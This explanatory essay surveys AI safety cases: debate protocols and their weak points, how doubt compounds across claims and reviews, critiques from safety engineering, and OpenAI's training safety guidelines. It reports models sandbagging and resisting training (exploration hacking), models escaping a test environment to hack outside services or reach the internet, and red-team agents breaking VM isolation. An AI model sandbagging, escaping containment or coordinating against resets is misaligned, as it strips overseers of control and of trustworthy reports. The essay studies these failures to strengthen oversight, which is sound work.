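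More recent work makes the gap look more serious. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform selectively. The models then resisted further training on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still doing well on related ones. The researchers had built in this resistance, so the experiment doesn't show that it arises on its own. But they also found that current frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about holding back when they know enough about their training.

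**Does good play mean correct answers?** Debate is needed because people can't check the agent's answers directly. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare it with an imaginary procedure in which a judge rules on every branch of argument and counterargument, which would take far too many resources to run. The developer has to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, and then argue that those answers are mostly true.

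The main obstacle to the proof is the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater breaks a claim into parts so difficult that neither side can find the flaw, even if both know there is one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a possible solution in June 2025, a month after the sketch. In their version of debate, a prover splits up the claim and an estimator gives each part a probability. The prover must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can locate the flaw, the prover can't do this and the estimator wins.

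However, an honest prover also loses if its argument would collapse after small changes in those probabilities. This errs on the side of safety, but the method won't be much use if many research questions depend on such arguments. An early version of the paper also defined this stability condition wrongly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the co-authors, none of them at AISI, found and fixed the error, but a safety case written in the meantime would have cited a faulty proof.

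Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, improved on this for the same class of problems. Suppose a debater says that most papers on a question support her, and that two-thirds of them do. If she's wrong about the majority, at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all the papers must be ones she has misreported. Her opponent can pick one of her supporting papers at random and will catch her out with probability:

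(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

If she claims only 50 papers out of 99, one false entry overturns the majority, and her opponent may have to check all 50 to find it. Li and colleagues let the opponent win by showing that the argument is this fragile. Their guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does. But in an argument three levels deep, the 1/4 becomes 1/64, and the developer has to repeat the debate many times. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box.

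Further progress therefore depends on knowing more about how people judge, which Buhl and colleagues expected to be one of the hardest parts of the case. Judges' random mistakes should average out in training, but a debater can learn to exploit consistent ones. The sketch also uses an AI model to simulate the human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, in which debate made human judges more accurate. In over 40 experiments with weaker AI models as judges, debate's effect on accuracy ranged from a significant improvement to a decline. A developer would have to show that its simulated judge responds to debate as people do.

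*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even if the judge reaches a correct verdict, accurate statements can carry a misleading framing that could affect what the judge decides next. Irving thinks that the many experiments that found no obfuscated arguments were too underpowered to detect them, so their results aren't very reassuring.

To keep the agent honest, Buhl and colleagues would continue the training during deployment. The developer would use debate to assess every answer and action, and would update the model at regular intervals. The claim that the agent will stay honest is the most straightforward of the four, but it depends on the agent being unable to do much damage between updates.

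Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about each remaining error and argue that sabotage takes more bad actions than the agent can fit into one run. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a run has 1,000 actions, one in 1,000 is bad on average, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of ten in one run is roughly one in ten million. But an agent with the same average could behave perfectly for 99 runs and take 100 bad actions in the next. Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop the agent from coordinating across runs. Buhl and colleagues admit that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that copies might coordinate without communicating because they are the same model.

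They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". It also covers only settings where a few mistakes are tolerable, which probably excludes the most dangerous systems.

The sketch has been more useful as a research plan. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how AISI's alignment team used safety cases to split the problem into parts that people could work on in parallel. AISI has since published a list of open problems, which include finding a protocol immune to exploration hacking and a protocol that lets the estimator block questions that exploit human bias. In February 2026, AISI announced the first 60 projects funded by its Alignment Project, which had raised £27 million.

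*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented use of scalable oversight protocols in production at a frontier lab, although Li and colleagues mention large-scale mathematical training in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. Irving has left AISI and co-founded a nonprofit called Resolution. In June 2026 he told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast that nobody had a strong argument that the AI companies' plans would work.

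### How doubt adds up

Like the cyber template, the debate sketch treats each claim as true or false, but Buhl and colleagues say that a real safety case should preferably use probabilities. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the four main claims (an invented figure) and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four hold is:

0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

The four claims may well not be independent, since a scheming model could undermine several at once. Each has a 5% chance of failing, so however they are related, the chance that at least one fails is at most 4 × 5% = 20%, and the chance that all four hold is at least 80%. If the failures always coincide, the chance that all four hold rises to 95%. To be sure of at least 99% overall, the reviewer would need 99.75% confidence in each claim.

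Overall confidence is lower when calculated one level down. The first claim rests on three narrower claims, the second and fourth rest on two each, and the third rests directly on evidence, so there are eight claims to count, including the third itself. If each is 95% likely to be true, the probability that all eight are true is about 66% if they are independent and at least 60% if they are not.

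Separate arguments for the same conclusion can lower the chance that a safety case fails. If two arguments each have a 20% chance of failing, and they fail independently, both fail only 4% of the time. This is why Buhl and colleagues suggest combining debate with evidence from tests of behaviour or from the model's internals. But if one hidden flaw, such as a model faking good behaviour, would defeat both arguments, the second may add almost nothing, leaving the chance of failure close to 20%.

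The 95% is hard to justify. Balesni and colleagues think that numerical estimates of scheming risk made with current methods would very likely be miscalibrated. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) tried to quantify their confidence in a cyber inability argument and found it difficult, though trying to do so can improve a safety case by exposing weak points. They propose a method for deciding which possible objections to investigate first, and using language models as a panel of experts to estimate how likely the lowest-level claims are to be true. The panel should make the estimates easier to reproduce, but the models could all make the same mistake.

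AISI had listed this problem in February 2025, when Buhl and colleagues wrote that they didn't know how to quantify confidence in the various arguments. They also didn't know which notation works best, how far arguments and test results generalise, or how to specify the top-level claim. The sketches specify that claim differently. The misuse case sets a limit on expected harm, while the scheming and debate sketches rule out "unacceptable" risks or outcomes without giving a general definition. Until developers settle what the top-level claim should be, an 81% for one system may not measure the same thing as an 81% for another.

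## How critics and developers have responded

Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. justified safety cases for AI partly by their record in other industries, and both cited a 2016 review co-written by Ibrahim Habli. Ten years after that review, Feakins, Habli and a third colleague argue that AI researchers have adopted the term without much of the method. The three come from safety engineering and law, and weren't among the partners AISI named in 2024. They criticise the whole line of research that includes Irving's post, the cyber template and the scheming sketch, rather than the post in particular.

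Some critics argue that if safety cases deserve trust because they worked for nuclear plants and aircraft, AI researchers have to adopt whatever made them work there. Otherwise, the researchers should say they are presenting safety evidence at deployment. This is a good argument against relying on the precedent, but it doesn't show that AI safety cases are useless. Writing out an argument might help a developer even if no other industry had ever tried it.

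### Safety from the start of development

Feakins and colleagues mainly object to the timing of AI safety cases. In safety engineering, work on a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. People writing AI safety cases mostly start with a finished model and argue that it's safe to release because nobody has found anything seriously wrong with it. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing what happens when a bird hits it is one step among many.

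For an AI developer, the earlier decisions might include what to leave out of the training data so that the model learns less about weapons. Before anyone builds a new kind of model, managers might also ask whether better performance would come with reasoning that people can't follow.

The complaint fits the cyber template well, since the template barely covers how the developer made the model, but it fits the debate sketch badly, because most of that argument is about training. Buhl and colleagues also wrote in 2024 that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, and they counted design, training and fine-tuning as development. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge some of this but think the treatment is thin. They also object to a 2025 paper by AISI's Benjamin Hilton and colleagues, which they read as implying that arguments from organisational culture matter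 only for weak systems. They think a careful organisation matters even more when the system is more capable.

Some of their other objections are about how safety cases are written and reviewed. In the cyber template, the claim about novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument explaining why that evidence is enough. Clymer and colleagues had suggested reviewing each safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it.

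They also ask who decides what counts as a hazard. Clymer and colleagues considered only catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. If a developer gave a model a slightly wrong goal, a safety engineer would record that as a hazard, then estimate how likely it is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. Someone who looks only for catastrophes might not record it at all.

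Feakins and colleagues propose that developers follow the usual sequence of listing the hazards, removing those they can, making the rest less likely or less severe, and keeping a log of what they did. A named "risk owner" then accepts the remaining risk or pays to reduce it further. In their example, a model has learned information relevant to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The developer can't remove all of this information from the training data, so it uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Some requests still get through, so the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. The risk owner might have to accept that, as a side effect, training on human feedback can make a model more inclined to flatter its users.

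This would leave a much better record of who decided what. But it runs into trouble with the largest risks. Safety engineers combine the probability of a harm with its severity, and Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity of human extinction looks infinite. Any probability above zero, however small, then gives the same answer:

p × ∞ = ∞

They suggest that the "grossly disproportionate" test, which the Ministry of Defence also applies, eases the problem, but it's hard to see how. If the harm is infinite, no precaution is too expensive, and the company can never stop adding more. Someone still has to put a finite value on the harm or set a maximum acceptable probability, and the safety engineering literature doesn't contain either number for AI.

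### Confirmation bias and paperwork

Safety engineers also have doubts about safety cases. Nancy Leveson of MIT argued in 2011 that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away the rest. She thought safety analysts should try to show that the system is *unsafe*.

The RAF Nimrod lost in 2006 is the standard example of a flawed safety case. Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the case widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had been flying for decades. They treated the work as documentation, and the contractor presented it as finished although 40% of the hazards were still marked "open".

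According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AISI partner, thinks that safety cases for AI make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues worried that a developer with one compelling safety case could stop testing. Feakins and colleagues answer that both criticisms apply to safety cases done badly, and that developers who do them properly gather evidence about risks throughout development and keep testing after release. That is how textbooks describe safety cases, but the rules for the Nimrod's safety case came from the same textbooks.

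AISI's 2025 post includes a procedure that should help. Buhl and colleagues have a writer send the safety case to a red team, whose job is to challenge the argument. The red team either returns it with comments or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also send it back. Buhl and colleagues also want people to keep using the document, which would be an improvement on a report that nobody reads again. If a jailbreak appears on social media, for instance, the response team could check whether the safety case already allows for it.

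The procedure doesn't require the red team to come from outside the company, and sending the case to a third party is only one of its examples. The choice involves a trade-off that *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes for audits: in-house auditors pose less of a security risk than outsiders, but their independence is more doubtful.

A less obvious problem is that the writer can keep trying. Suppose a safety case has a flaw that nobody can fix, and each review has a 50% chance of missing it. (The figure is invented.) If the writer rewords the case after each rejection and may submit it three times, the chance that it eventually gets through is:

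1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

This assumes that each review starts afresh. A red team that remembered the flaw would do much better, so it matters that the same people see every version, or at least every earlier objection. Even then, the reviewers are checking the argument they were given, and Leveson also worries about hazards the writer never looked for. A red team will find those only if it has the time and access to investigate the system independently.

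### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI adopted the idea after losing control of some of its models. In July 2026, models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company paused parts of its training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, which train a model by rewarding it for doing well at tasks, on hold for longer. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

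In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should now be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Most earlier AI safety cases concerned deployment, while OpenAI's would come before or during training, roughly as Feakins and colleagues had asked.

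*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes three technical parts of OpenAI's guidelines on AI training safety. The developer has to reduce the chance that training produces bad behaviour, for instance by repairing tasks that a model can cheat on. It has to contain the model in a secure environment and keep records that nobody can alter. Finally, it has to monitor the run closely enough to catch known kinds of misconduct.

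The guidelines also address confirmation bias. Someone other than the safety case's writer looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond to this report. The report is similar to the risk case that the Ministry of Defence turned down, and it goes further than AISI's procedure by requiring a separate risk estimate. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the safety case, and any one of them can veto the run.

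Individual vetoes turn the earlier arithmetic round. If each of three leaders has a 50% chance of missing a fatal flaw, and they judge independently, all three miss it only 12.5% of the time. Allowing three submissions, each reviewed afresh, raises that to 33%:

1 − (1 − 0.125)³ ≈ 33%

But they all work for the same company, read the same documents and face the same release dates, so their mistakes will probably coincide more often than this.

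Under the guidelines, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by a deadline. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because a hurried engineer could presumably keep the run going by acknowledging the alert without resolving it. OpenAI has since described a stricter trigger for one kind of failure. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). The same report says OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop.

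If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI is supposed to be ready to pause every affected run at once. After a serious incident, it would investigate the cause, notify affected outsiders as soon as possible, and publish its conclusions when the investigation ends. Internal oversight bodies can see the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check it. OpenAI was still putting these measures into practice when it published the guidelines.

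### The restart and the people involved

Training had resumed by 24 October. The day before, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explained how the company had moved training and evaluation into offline environments and used its strongest models to attack the boundaries. The attacking agents found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. Because the red team was evidently good enough to find these holes, a failure to find more would be some evidence of security. But this work concerns containment, which is only one of the three technical parts. It's unclear whether OpenAI also completed a full safety case with a dissenting report before the restart, or showed one to anybody outside the company.

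How well the dissenting report works will depend on whether people feel free to dissent. Months before the July hack, two employees emailed OpenAI's executives to warn that its security was inadequate. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to a New York Times investigation that ran in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The new guidelines might not have changed the warning or the reply, but the employees could have put their warning in a document that the training team had to answer.

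David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned soon after the guidelines appeared. He blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule, saying the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

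OpenAI has also dismissed three safety researchers with close ties to this work. Jasmine Wang led a team at AISI before co-leading OpenAI's safety cases programme, and Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak helped write the 2024 scheming sketch. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three say that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts as they used to. They deny being the source of a leak to the press. The letter gives their side of a dispute and doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed them. But if they're right about the effect on their colleagues, it will be harder to find someone willing to write a frank dissenting report.

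### Other developers

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies generally specify which capabilities call for stronger precautions. A safety case is a narrower argument that one particular system meets the policy.

Google DeepMind has kept closest to that idea. Under the third version of its framework, from September 2025, the company reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a relevant capability threshold. It also does this for large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic published three sketches of possible safety case components in 2024, but its current policy relies on periodic risk reports, in which it assesses the dangers of its models and the precautions against them. Risk reports are the better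 format for anyone who shares Leveson's worry, because a company can conclude in one that the danger is high or unknown, whereas in a safety case it has to argue that the danger is acceptable. But a company can publish an honest report of a serious risk and proceed anyway, unless some other rule stops it.

OpenAI has proposed rules that would bind its competitors as well as itself. Developers would have to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, starting with a check on how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI argues that a company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

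### What public bodies can require

AISI's work is not backed by any equivalent of the offshore safety case regulations. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, AISI warned that risks are now emerging earlier, while developers are still building their models. It offered to help work out best practice, which might later inform formal standards, but said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

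AISI can't require developers to produce safety cases. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power even to make companies hand over models for testing. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and AISI regained access only after 17 days. AISI can therefore offer to red-team a safety case, but it can't insist on seeing one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for private assurance firms, which Britain's national accreditation body could certify. These firms might supply the independent reviewers that AISI's procedure leaves optional.

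The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants Parliament to go further. *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. Developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before release, and nobody independently verifies their claims. The government also lacks adequate controls over training and internal use, and has no power to halt a deployment. The committee praises AISI but stresses that it isn't a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation guarantees nothing when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

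The committee recommends a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, among other measures. It also thinks the government, answerable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. That would settle who sets the limit that a safety case has to meet, which Goemans and colleagues left to someone else in 2024, but not what the limit should be or how to tell whether a model is within it.

British law would also have limited reach. The committee notes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the advanced models, outside the UK's jurisdiction. It has therefore begun collecting evidence on how the UK could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure an international convention on AI safety.
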